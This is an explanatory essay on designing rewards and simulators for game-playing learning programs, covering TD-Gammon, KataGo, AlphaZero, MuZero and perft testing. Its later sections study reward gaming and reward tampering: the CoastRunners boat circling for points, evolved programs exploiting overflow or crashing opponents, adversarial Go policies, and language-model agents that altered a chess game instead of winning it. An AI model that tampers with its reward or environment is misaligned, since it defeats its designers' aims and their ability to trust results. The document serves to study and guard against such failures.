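In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces, called checkers, around a board and off the end. The winner collects double the stake for a gammon, when the opponent has taken no checkers off, and triple for a backgammon, when the opponent also has checkers left in the farthest quadrant of the board.

In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1991), Tesauro began with a reward of 1 if White won and 0 if Black won, so the network's output estimated White's probability of winning. Because this reward counts a gammon (a double win) the same as a single win, it gives a program no incentive to try for a gammon or to avoid losing one.

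For TD-Gammon, the program that grew out of this work, Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used four outputs: a single win for White, a gammon for White, a single win for Black and a gammon for Black. The final reward had four matching components. He left out triple wins because they are so rare. At the usual stakes, the expected outcome for White is

P(White single) + 2P(White gammon) − P(Black single) − 2P(Black gammon),

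and TD-Gammon chose the move with the best expected outcome for the side to play. Suppose one move leads to 60% single wins and 40% single losses, for an expected outcome of 0.20. Another leads to 35% single wins, 20% gammons and 45% single losses, for an expected outcome of 0.30. The second move wins less often but earns more.

Separate outputs also let a designer change the value of a gammon without retraining the network. GNU Backgammon does this in matches, using a network trained for money games. The method is approximate because the network estimates how games end when both players are playing for money, and players who no longer need a gammon would take fewer risks to get one.

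### How the match score changes the prices

Backgammon players often play a match to a fixed number of points. What matters then is how each game changes the chance of winning the match. Zare (2001), in *Gammon Price*, measures the worth of a gammon as

(gammon win − single win) / (single win − single loss).

In a money game this ratio is (2 − 1) / (1 − (−1)), or 0.5, so a player should give up at most half a percentage point of wins for each extra percentage point of gammons.

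Zare compares a safe play that always wins a single game with a risky play that wins 90% of the time, including 15% gammons. The table gives the value of each play when the stake has doubled to 2. Match values are chances of winning the match against an equally skilled opponent.

| Situation | Loss | Single win | Gammon | Safe play | Risky play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money game | −2 | +2 | +4 | +2 | +1.9 |
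| Match to 5, behind 3–1 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 52.5% |
| Match to 5, ahead 3–1 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The risky play is right only for the player who is behind. For that player, a single win levels the match, while a gammon wins it. The leader needs only two points, which a single win already provides, so a gammon adds nothing.

For longer matches, players look up the chance of winning from each score in a match equity table. Kazaross's *Match Equities* describes one he made with David Rockwell by having GNU's program play out every score in a 15-point match 38,880 times. When both players need seven points, winning a single game raises a player's chance of taking the match from 50% to 56.3%, winning a gammon raises it to 62.7%, and losing a single game lowers it to 43.7%. The gammon price is therefore about 0.51, close to its value in money games. At other scores it can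 be zero or, in one of Zare's tables, as high as 1.46.

A designer could avoid setting these values by hand by treating the whole match as one game, with a reward for winning it and the score included in the state. The program can then learn what each result is worth at each score. The values depend on who is playing, but small errors in them do little harm. According to Kazaross, a player using the new table would win only 50.04% of 11-point matches against one using the table from XG, another strong program.

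The doubling cube complicates even games played for money. Either player can offer to double the stake, and the opponent must accept or forfeit the current stake. Tesauro left the cube out of TD-Gammon's training and later added a separate formula for doubling decisions. Zare estimates that the cube lowers the gammon price in money games from 0.5 to about 0.43, because a player who turns a losing game around can profit from doubling.

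This difference can change the best move. In one of Zare's positions, an attacking play wins 7.4 percentage points less often than a safe play but gains 16.7 points in gammons, so it is better only if the gammon price is above 0.44. The attack is better without the cube, but with the cube, simulations by the program Snowie favoured the safe play by 0.014 of the stake. A reward that ignores the cube ranks these two plays in the wrong order for someone playing with it, though the resulting loss is very small.

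### Winning more often or by more

Go poses a similar problem, because every game has a margin as well as a winner. Suppose a program can choose between a safe move with a 99% chance of winning by half a point and an ambitious move with a 90% chance of winning by twenty. Suppose also that if it loses, it loses by the same margin after either move.

With a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the safe move is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 and the ambitious one 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. With a reward equal to the margin, the safe move is worth 0.49 points and the ambitious one 16. The ambitious move is better under the margin reward unless its losses average more than about 175 points. A designer who wants wins should use the win-or-loss reward, even though the margin contains more information about each game.

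*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) tested the margin reward on a 9×9 board. The researchers modified Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, to predict and maximise the final score difference. A new network still had to win at least 55% of 400 games against the current best network to replace it. Training stalled after 1.4 million self-play games.

The resulting program lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, though it had a clear advantage several times. In balanced positions it repeatedly tried to increase its lead instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. It was also weaker than SAI, which the same team built to learn from wins and losses. One would expect these faults from a margin reward, but a single training run isn't enough to conclude that every such program would be weaker.

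### Moves that give points away

Programs that learn only from wins and losses have a different fault. Once they are well ahead, they often play moves that lose points. If two moves both win 99.9% of the time, the program has no reason to choose the one that wins by more. A move that gives up three points to remove a small danger can even be better.

This is awkward for teachers and analysts, who want to know which move was worth most. A student who copied the program's endgame could learn to give points away. A win-loss reward also helps little in a handicap game, where the stronger player gives the weaker one extra stones at the start. Against a capable opponent, the stronger player may begin so far behind that every move has almost the same small chance of winning.

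A winning program can also lose its lead, and the win, through slack moves, as Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) observe in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*. In the small game they studied, two chess kings start at opposite ends of a 3×9 board, and each tries to reach the other's end or capture the other king. A game that lasts too long is a draw. Programs that learned only from wins, draws and losses took time to stop making moves that let the game run too long against a perfect opponent. Even at the end of training, they did not resist as long as possible in lost positions. Programs with an extra reward for quick wins soon learned to play perfectly.

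If a program could calculate exactly which positions are won, a slack move would do no harm as long as it kept the win and the program went on to finish the game. A learning program can only estimate this, and a larger lead leaves more room for later mistakes. A secondary reward for margin or speed can therefore help a program win, provided it doesn't outweigh the reward for winning.

### Bringing the score back in

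KataGo adds the margin to the ordinary reward. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced the program, explains that the purpose was to make it more useful for analysing human games and playing with handicaps. For a final margin of x points, KataGo's search tries to maximise the expected value of

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the average margin the network predicts at the start of the search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The curve is steepest near x₀ and flattens far from it, so the formula rewards likely small gains without placing much value on unlikely large ones.

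The score term can still outweigh a sizeable difference in winning chances. On a 19×19 board with c = 0.4 and a predicted margin of zero, the safe move in the earlier example is worth 0.987 and the ambitious move 0.965. With a predicted margin of 8 points, roughly midway between the two moves' averages, the values become 0.884 and 0.904, so KataGo's formula ranks the ambitious move higher even though it loses ten times as often. A designer who cares only about winning would call that an error, but one who wants a good analysis tool might accept it.

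SAI instead keeps the win-loss reward. Its network estimates how bonus points would change the chance of winning, and its search can give imaginary bonus points to the side that is behind. If the opponent gets ten extra points, the half-point win becomes a loss and only the ambitious move can win. This encourages the program to build a larger lead, but the designer must still decide how many points to give.

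Schmidt and colleagues tried to avoid setting such a trade-off by hand. Their method needs only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best, such as from a quick loss to a quick win. The reward for a game is 2f − 1, where f is the fraction of recent training games with a worse outcome for that player's side. In their small game, this reward also led to perfect play, though learning started more slowly.

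However, a ranking alone doesn't determine how much risk to take. That also depends on the reward for each result, which is set here by the frequency of past outcomes. If half of recent games were losses and the rest wins, the narrowest win would earn a reward close to 0, hardly more than the narrowest loss. A program could then take large risks to turn a narrow win into a large one. Schmidt and colleagues offer an optional bonus for winning, which widens the gap but means the designer must again choose a number.

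### Changing the rules of chess

If a program learns to play from the reward and the rules, changing the rules should change its play. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues tested nine variants of chess, each with one main change. They trained AlphaZero from scratch on each variant with the same settings, then had it play 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

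One variant keeps every legal move of ordinary chess but makes stalemate a win for the player who forces it. In the faster games, 37.2% of all wins came by stalemate. Tomašev and colleagues caution that this figure is inflated, because AlphaZero earned the same reward for stalemate and checkmate and often chose stalemate when both were available. The variant also produced fewer draws than ordinary chess. Changing the value of stalemate even affected the value of opening moves, making an opening called the Dutch Defence better for White.

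In other variants, AlphaZero often used the newly allowed moves. When pawns could move sideways, they did so in 99.6% of games. When pawns could advance two squares from anywhere on the board, 94% of games included a move that the standard rules forbid. Without castling, AlphaZero no longer strongly favoured the Berlin Defence, an opening in which White's main reply is to castle.

Tomašev and colleagues had no independent opponents to measure how well each version played, so some differences between variants may arise because the program learned some variants better than others. Still, the same program with the same settings learned markedly different styles of play when the rules changed.

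### Perfect for winning, but not for every aim

In the variant that lets players capture their own pieces, AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen. Most of these captures were unnecessary and came when it was already winning. Its reward was the same for a fast win as for a slow one, so wasting the queen did not reduce its reward. Rewarding all wins equally is right if the aim is to win, but wrong if the aim is to produce beautiful games or clear lessons. Tomašev and colleagues turned to Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, to judge the appeal of the new variants.

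A reward for winning doesn't teach a program to play like a person. For some opening rolls in backgammon, experts had favoured "slotting" for 30 years. Slotting leaves a checker exposed in the hope of securing a valuable point on the next turn. TD-Gammon rated moving one of the rearmost checkers more highly. Tesauro reports that a few leading players tried this after reading the analysis in 1992, and that by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournaments. A designer who wanted a program to imitate the experts of 1990 would have counted TD-Gammon's choice as an error.

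## Building a simulator that is exact and cheap

Once the designer has settled the rules and the value of each result, the program needs a simulator to generate games it can learn from. Tomašev and colleagues could train AlphaZero on nine chess variants because they only had to change the rules in the simulator for each one.

### Why a chess simulator is not a model of chess

A correct chess program simulates the game exactly because the rules create the game, whether people play it with wooden pieces or computers play it in memory. When the program moves a knight, the new position is exactly the one the rules require. A flight simulator, by contrast, estimates how a real aircraft would behave, and the estimate can be wrong.

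A program therefore loses nothing when it moves from training to real games. AlphaZero spent about 40 milliseconds on each chess move in training and had a minute per move in its first match against Stockfish. The opponent and the thinking time changed, but the legal moves stayed the same and checkmate still won the game.

Two simulators can represent moves differently and still implement the same game. *Ludax* (Todd, Padula and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for describing the rules of a board game, which software then turns into fast code for graphics chips. One part of a Ludax description gives the legal moves and their effects, and another lists the ways the game can end, in the order the program should check them. In Connect Four, players drop discs into the columns of an upright grid. An older system, Ludii, represents a move as a choice of column. Ludax represents it as a choice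 of empty cell, which is legal only if it is at the bottom or directly above a disc. A learning program chooses from a different list of actions in each system, but the possible games and their results are identical.

### Checking the moves by counting them

A simulator with a bug in its rules simulates a different game. Chess programmers look for such bugs with a test called perft, which plays out and counts every sequence of legal moves of a given length. White has 20 first moves, 16 with pawns and 4 with knights, and Black has 20 replies to each, which makes 400 two-move sequences. After that, the number of legal moves varies from position to position, so multiplication no longer gives the count.

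OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the correct totals in *Number of possible chess games at the end of the n-th ply*. (A ply is one move by one player.) OEIS also lists the totals for chess without the rules that protect the king, so a player may leave the king under attack and the opponent may capture it.

| Half-moves | Correct total | Total without king safety |
|---|---|---|
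| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 |
| 3 | 8,902 | 8,902 |
| 4 | 197,281 | 197,742 |
| 5 | 4,865,609 | 4,897,256 |

A programmer who forgot that a move can't leave one's own king in check would get three correct totals and then a fourth that is 461 sequences too high. To find the cause, they can compare the total for each first move with the figure from a trusted program, play a move whose totals differ, and repeat the comparison from there. This leads to a single position where the two programs list different legal moves.

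Five half-moves are not enough to test every rule. Castling is first possible on the seventh half-move, and promotion, in which a pawn reaches the last row and becomes another piece, on the ninth. There are about 2.4 trillion sequences of nine half-moves, so programmers usually test these rules by counting from other starting positions.

Even extensive counting can miss a bug. *You gotta love Perft... just not too much!* describes how Bryant's program Colossus passed the standard tests and searched hundreds of billions of positions, then announced a false checkmate. Black could block the check by promoting a pawn, but one routine overlooked this move when the pawn was black. In training, such a bug would end the game early and reward White for a win that had not happened. Counting the sequences of just two half-moves from that position would have exposed the bug, because Colossus missed four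 of the 390, one for each piece the pawn could become.

The people who replied to Bryant disagreed about the best remedy. Uri Blass suggested adding up shallow counts over a large collection of positions from real games, since nobody can think of every awkward case in advance. Martin Sedlak preferred a few dozen artificial positions because he thought nearly all real positions test nothing unusual. Shallow counts take so little computation that a designer can do both.

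Move counts also do little to check game results. A program could award every checkmate to the wrong player and still produce the right totals. The standard totals don't account for draws by threefold repetition, which a player has to claim. In AlphaZero's version of chess these draws are automatic, and one can come after eight half-moves if both players twice move a knight out and back. A correct program for that version would therefore produce lower totals than the standard ones from the ninth half-move on. A designer needs a separate set of positions with known results, covering every way the game can end.

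### What AlphaZero used the rules for

AlphaZero used the rules both to play its training games and to look ahead before each move. Its search ran 800 simulations per move in training. Each simulation followed a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that the neural network rated highly or that earlier simulations had rarely tried. Silver and colleagues list three uses of the rules within this search:

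- generating the position that follows a sequence of moves
- detecting that a game has ended
- scoring the finished game

The network estimated the result when a simulation stopped at an unfinished position, but the search used the exact result when the simulation reached checkmate or a draw. The search averaged the values from many simulations, so errors in the network's estimates tended to cancel out. An error in the rules would not cancel out, because it would recur every time a simulation reached the same situation.

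AlphaZero also used the rules to encode positions and moves for the network, and it used the typical number of legal moves to set how much randomness to add to its search. Its only other built-in knowledge of chess was the limit on game length. Stockfish, by contrast, had hand-made features for judging a position, a book of openings and tables of perfect endgame play.

### How little one result teaches

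Learning from results alone takes many games, because each result carries so little information. Information theory measures this in bits. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information in one result is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The result of a game without draws gives at most one bit of information on average, when both players are equally likely to win. If one player wins 90% of the time, it gives only 0.47 bits, and if a beginner loses every game to an expert, it gives none. If draws are possible, the maximum is 1.58 bits, reached when all three results are equally likely. In AlphaZero's 1,000-game match against Stockfish, which produced mostly draws, the average was about 0.67 bits.

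The result also doesn't show which moves mattered. A player may win a game of chess after making 40 moves, some good, some bad and some that made no difference. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Playing many games makes it easier to judge a move, because the effects of the other moves average out.

Suppose one opening move wins 51% of games and another wins 50%, with no draws. After n games with each, the difference between the two observed win rates has a standard deviation of about √(0.5/n). The true difference of one percentage point is twice this standard deviation when n is 20,000. A designer would therefore need 40,000 games to compare two moves in one position with modest confidence.

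AlphaZero learned more efficiently than this. Its network could apply what it learned in one position to similar ones, and it learned from the search as well as the result. For every position in a game, training adjusted the network's probability for each move towards the fraction of simulations in which the search had tried it. This gave the network guidance about individual moves, but required 800 simulations per position.

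Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate the training games:

| Game | Training games | Hours | Games per second | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 | About 1,360 | 40 ms |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 | About 560 | 80 ms |
| Go | 21 million | 34 | About 170 | 200 ms |

If each chip worked on one chess move at a time, the chips together made 125,000 moves a second and ran 100 million simulations a second to choose them, or more than three trillion simulations over the nine hours. Playing 44 million games one after another, at an hour each, would take about 5,000 years.

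### Making a simulator faster without changing the game

A programmer can often speed up a board-game simulator without making it less accurate. A simple program might detect a win in tic-tac-toe by searching outward from the last mark in every direction. A faster one stores the eight possible lines and checks them all at once. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, Ludax keeps a record of connected pieces and updates it after each move instead of tracing every connection again.

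Todd and colleagues compared Ludax with Ludii on ten games, with both producing data in a form suited to machine learning. At its fastest, Ludax was about 3 times as fast as Ludii in English draughts and about 450 times as fast in Hex.

Physics simulators usually have to give up some accuracy for speed. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023), a survey of robot simulators, found that each one relaxes the physical laws of contact and friction in some way. Computing hard contact between solid objects is slow and can be unstable, so many simulators treat contact as slightly springy. *CLASH* (2026) explains that this lets simulated objects sink into each other, which real ones would not do. According to *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, a simulated part might then slide into a tight slot where a real one would jam. The survey also warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit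 such errors.

The errors can also spoil the result that the reward depends on. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes simulated robots that put an object in the right place. A faulty contact calculation then threw the object out again, and the test recorded a failure.

### Hide-and-seek in a simulated world

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulation with walls, ramps and movable boxes. At each step after a preparation period, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. Players who strayed too far from the play area received −10.

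The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in using ramps. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games, the seekers had learned to move a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. The researchers, who had expected ramp locking to be the last new strategy, called this box surfing.

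Box surfing was possible because the code let players push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground, so a player who held a box while standing on it could move both. This was not an error in the contact physics, but other tricks did exploit the physics. Packt Hub, a technology site, described hiders who used faulty contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers who launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that programs quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

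Whether these tricks count as errors depends on the aim. If the aim is to win the game as coded, box surfing is as legitimate as castling in chess. But Baker and colleagues wanted behaviour grounded in the physical world, and listed removing such exploits as a goal for future research. For that aim, the simulator was a model of the physical world, and the players earned reward by exploiting its inaccuracies.

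### MuZero and the rules it still needed

AlphaZero's successor MuZero tests whether a program needs the rules at all. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside AlphaZero's search with a model that the program learned from experience. The model has three parts:

- h turns recent positions into a list of numbers, called the hidden state.
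- g takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- f takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the final result.

Training requires only that the hidden state lead to accurate predictions of rewards, results and the moves the search would choose, so the state doesn't have to represent a board. The researchers trained the model to predict five moves ahead along games that MuZero had played. For chess, they gave it the last 100 positions, rather than the eight AlphaZero received, so that it could predict draws correctly.

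| Task | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the next position during search | Rules | Learned model |
| Finding legal moves during search | Rules | Rules for the current position, learned model after that |
| Recognising the end of a game during search | Rules | No special treatment, and the search may continue past the end |
| Running and scoring the actual games | Rules | Rules |

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. In Go, its model also did as well as AlphaZero's exact simulator in searches of up to 10 seconds per move, about 100 times as long as those in training. Longer searches helped much less in Atari games, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest the model may have been less accurate there.

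MuZero looked ahead without using the rules of the game, apart from the list of legal moves in the current position. "Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" describes it as having no knowledge of the rules, but the real rules still decided when each training game ended and who won, and the program received −1, 0 or +1 accordingly. The designer therefore still had to write the reward and the rules for when to give it. MuZero needed the real rules less often, since it could plan each move with 800 simulations in its own model and then use the real simulator once to play it.

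The real results also corrected the model. If MuZero wrongly predicted that a line of play would win, it could try that line, lose the game and receive −1. Training would then lower the prediction.

A robot policy trained entirely inside a learned simulator has no such correction. In one test from *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), the learned simulators predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of 512 practice runs, but the same policies fell in all 80 runs in a physics simulator. The recordings used to build the learned simulators contained no falls.

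## Checking the rules, the code and the machine for loopholes

Even with a correct simulator, a designer has to check whether a program could earn the reward without winning in the way the designer intended. Board games offer strong protection against this because the rules fix which moves are legal, and the program can only choose among them. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero a fixed list of 362 choices in Go, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a list of 11,259 in shogi. Neither list includes making two moves at once or changing the score.

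A program therefore cannot win by cheating. Every game starts from the position that the rules prescribe, and a legal move from a legal position always leads to another legal position, so every finished game is one the rules allow. The simulator gives +1 only to the side that won. A program that wins in an unexpected way has played well. TD-Gammon surprised backgammon experts by preferring another move to slotting, but the move it preferred was legal.

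This argument depends on three assumptions: the coded rules are the ones the designer has in mind, the reward measures what the designer wants, and the program can affect the world only by choosing moves. Researchers have recorded cases where each assumption failed.

### A win that Go players would call a loss

Under Tromp–Taylor scoring, a dead stone counts as alive unless the opponent captures it before the game ends. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that was trained to beat KataGo and learned to exploit this rule. The program, called the pass-adversary, wins by getting KataGo to pass too early.

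The pass-adversary began as a random network and played against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Before each move it ran a search of 600 simulations, using its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its first opponent was a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and Wang and colleagues brought in stronger versions as the adversary's win rate rose. Its training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics chip, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

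The pass-adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network of the time, which played without search. Even without search, that network plays about as well as a top-100 European player, yet the pass-adversary loses to human amateurs. It claims one corner of the board and scatters weak stones over the rest, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo then passes, the pass-adversary passes too, and the game ends. The pass-adversary scores its corner, but its stray stones keep KataGo from scoring the empty points in its much larger area, just as the white stone at a3 did to Black in the 5×5 example.

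Many Go players thought KataGo had really won. In the forum thread *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, several commenters argued that the stray stones were plainly dead and that players would have removed them under any rules people use. One compared the result to inventing a rule that five stones in a row wins, then beating KataGo under that rule. Another suggested that KataGo deserved congratulations for playing the way its human users would want.

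Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo lost under the rules it was using. KataGo trains under many sets of rules, and its network receives the current set as an input. KataGo's version of Tromp–Taylor was at least as common in training as any other set, and KataGo's creator estimated its share at between a few per cent and 20%. Wang and colleagues had also switched off an option that makes KataGo pass sooner to suit human opponents.

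KataGo's version of the rules removes dead stones automatically, but only from territory enclosed by groups that the opponent could not capture even with unlimited moves in a row. Wang and colleagues used this rule in their tests, and it made no difference because KataGo's groups were not secure enough. In the 5×5 example, Black's wall in column c looks safe, but White could capture it with five moves in a row in column b. The rule therefore leaves the white stone at a3 on the board, and White still wins. One commenter in the dispute claimed that KataGo had trained under this gentler rule and then lost under a harsher one, but later withdrew the claim.

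Another critic accepted that the rules were the same but doubted that training had taught KataGo much about this situation. Large territories full of stray stones rarely occur in normal games, so the network had few chances to learn that passing there loses. The critic also thought that teaching it to spot such positions might make it weaker elsewhere.

KataGo's behaviour with search supports the view that its network had made a mistake. With enough search, KataGo finds that passing would lose and plays on, whereas a program trying to win under human rules would have no reason to. At eight simulations per move, the pass-adversary still won 88% of games when it modelled KataGo's search exactly, but only 15% when it assumed that KataGo didn't search. A commenter quoted KataGo's creator as saying that the mistake could be reproduced in the network alone, but not with even a tiny amount of search.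 The researchers agree on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, that the attack stops working once KataGo searches a little. They also concede that KataGo is "in a way" right to expect a win, because it could easily capture most of the stray stones.

I think Wang and colleagues are right about KataGo, and the critics are right about the rules. KataGo's early pass earned a reward of −1, so the specification correctly rated the pass as bad and the learning was at fault. The pass-adversary earned +1. A designer who wants a program to win at Tromp–Taylor Go should accept that as a fair win, but one who wants a program to win at Go as people play it has rewarded a loss, because the coded rules are only a proxy for that goal.

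### How a repair can add a loophole

Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside its own secure territory. The pass-adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version. The change weakened KataGo only slightly. Without search, the new version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original.

However, the ban on passing created a new weakness. Sometimes two opposing groups are in a standoff called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points. The repaired version had to move, lost its stones and would have lost by 25.5 points. Another adversary learned to set up these positions on purpose, and it beat the repaired KataGo consistently but lost to the original. A repair that removes a legal move changes the game, so a designer should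 test it as carefully as the original rules. (Training against the repaired version also produced the "cyclic" attacks, which have nothing to do with passing.)

A designer can look for mismatches in the rules by scoring finished games twice, once with the coded rules and once with a procedure that removes dead stones, and studying every game in which the winner changes. Ordinary self-play may produce few such games, but an adversary trained against a fixed copy of the program can produce many more. The pass-adversary took little compute to train compared with KataGo.

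### When the score is not the goal

Code can follow the intended rules exactly and still reward the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers rewarded the program for its score, assuming that a program that scored well would also race well.

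The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles, timing each turn to hit the targets as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

This was legal play, and the game counted the points correctly. The mistake was treating points as a measure of racing. Suppose a full race earns 1,000 points and the loop earns 10 points a second. Circling then earns more than racing in any session longer than 100 seconds. A 500-point bonus for finishing would only raise that threshold to 150 seconds. Rewarding only the boat's finishing position would remove the incentive to circle. Even when a task is already a game with a score, a designer should check what earns points.

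Repairing a proxy often produces another proxy. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs by repeatedly keeping the best scorers and making varied copies of them. One of them, Krcah, wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, and some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some evolved into a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air. This improved their scores almost tenfold without any jumping. The editors chose the stories from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection shows that such failures happen but not how often.

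A program can also calculate the score incorrectly. In another of the stories, Feldt evolved a system for braking aircraft as they landed on a carrier. Solutions scored better if they put less force on the plane and pilot. Some used a force so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero and gave them a perfect score. Feldt had expected the problem to take many generations, so he suspected the simulator when nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once.

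The same mistake could occur in Go. A programmer might store the winning margin in a single byte that holds whole numbers from −128 to 127. A win by 200 points would then appear as a loss by 56. Close games would never reveal the bug, so the designer should also test the largest possible margins. Sudden success on a hard task is another good reason to check the code.

### A tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents

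Even a correct reward for a correctly coded game can fail if a move affects something other than the board. In 1997, students in a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Lehman and colleagues report that one entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by starting with a move extremely far away. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

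The network could name such squares because it calculated their coordinates with an exponential function, which turns an input of 14 into about 1.2 million. An opponent that stores every square needs about four trillion cells for a board that stretches a million squares in each direction. One that stored only the occupied squares would have had no trouble.

The distant move was legal, because a player on an unlimited board may use any empty square. But the tournament also counted a crash as a loss, so a program could win without getting five in a row. Cancelling games that end in a crash would only partly fix this, since a losing program could still crash its opponent to avoid defeat. Limiting the board would be better. AlphaZero's list of 362 moves does this for Go, so the program cannot choose a point off the board.

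A program with wider access has more ways to avoid playing the game. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues found that language-model agents with access to a computer sometimes altered a chess game instead of winning it.

### Reaching the code through legal moves

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates two ways of getting unintended reward. In reward gaming, a program exploits a mistake in the choice of what to reward, as in CoastRunners. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same distinction. A designer can fix gaming by changing the reward, but tampering calls for protecting the process that computes it.

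Restricting a player to the game's own controls doesn't always protect the score from tampering. Hackaday's *Teaching Mario to Play Pong and Snake Through Innumerable Exploits* (2014) describes how someone known as Masterjun made an unmodified copy of Super Mario World, a Nintendo game, run versions of the games Pong and Snake by sending signals through the controller ports alone. The demonstration ran on a real console, with the equivalent of eight controllers connected so that the new code would load quickly. In theory, a learning program could raise its own score in the same way.

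A controller could send every signal, but some sequences put the software into a state that the game's programmers had never intended. The argument for closure therefore holds only if the simulator responds correctly to every possible sequence of moves. A designer could check this directly for tic-tac-toe, where the nine squares have at most 3⁹, or 19,683, arrangements. Chess has far too many positions to check this way, so some uncertainty about the code always remains.

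A useful safeguard is to save the moves of each game and replay them in a second, independently written program. This program should confirm a win only if every move was legal and the final position is a win under the rules. It would have found no line of five in the tic-tac-toe games that ended in a crash, and it would reject a chess game in which a piece had changed squares between moves. If it removed dead stones, it would give a different result for the pass-adversary's games.

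The replay cannot catch every loophole. It would confirm the CoastRunners score, because the boat did hit the targets. The two programs might also share a bug, and a player that could edit the saved moves could make both programs report the wrong result.

### Does dependence on hardware make every reward imperfect?

A more general objection to calling any reward perfect is that a player might attack the computer that delivers it. Even a reward for winning at Go depends on a computer to hold the board and determine the winner. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a program that tampers with the sensor counting the score in a board game. It concludes that nobody can build a perfectly faithful version of an abstract goal, because some sequences of actions would physically replace whatever measures it.

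The usual theory of reinforcement learning assumes that a program can't tamper with its reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat the calculation of the reward as part of the environment, and assume the program can't change it arbitrarily. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the assumption with Alexei, an imaginary player who sees a video game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. The paper points out that real life doesn't have such clear boundaries.

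The objection becomes more serious as programs improve, because more training and better search make them more likely to find any route that exists from an ordinary game of Go to the scoring hardware. Such a route may still be so obscure that no training run ever finds it.

Whether a game is closed to loopholes depends on what the player can reach. A perfect specification has to match the aim only over the policies available to the player, and those depend on its available actions. If none of those actions can tamper with the scoring, it doesn't matter that someone with a screwdriver could. More training cannot create a loophole in a closed game. A program that can only choose among 362 moves in a correct simulator will use the extra training to play better Go.

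I think this reply works for the game as the rules define it, but it is harder to apply to a real machine. In Super Mario World, legal inputs can reach more than the programmers intended. Hardware can also have connections that nobody planned. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions an evolved circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead became a radio, picking up a regular signal from a nearby computer. A designer who tries to list everything a player can affect might therefore miss something.

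A small calculation shows how much such a gap matters. For each available policy, consider the probability that a game's recorded result differs from the correct one. Let ε be the highest of these probabilities. With rewards between −1 and +1, an incorrect result changes the reward by at most 2, so it changes a policy's expected return by at most 2ε:

|J_R(π) − J_A(π)| ≤ 2ε

The reward must therefore rank two policies correctly if their true values differ by more than 4ε. If no policy can corrupt more than one game in a million, the reward can misrank only policies whose true values are within 0.000004 of each other. That reward is not strictly perfect, but the difference is negligible. If a player can rewrite the result of any game, ε is 1 and the guarantee is useless.

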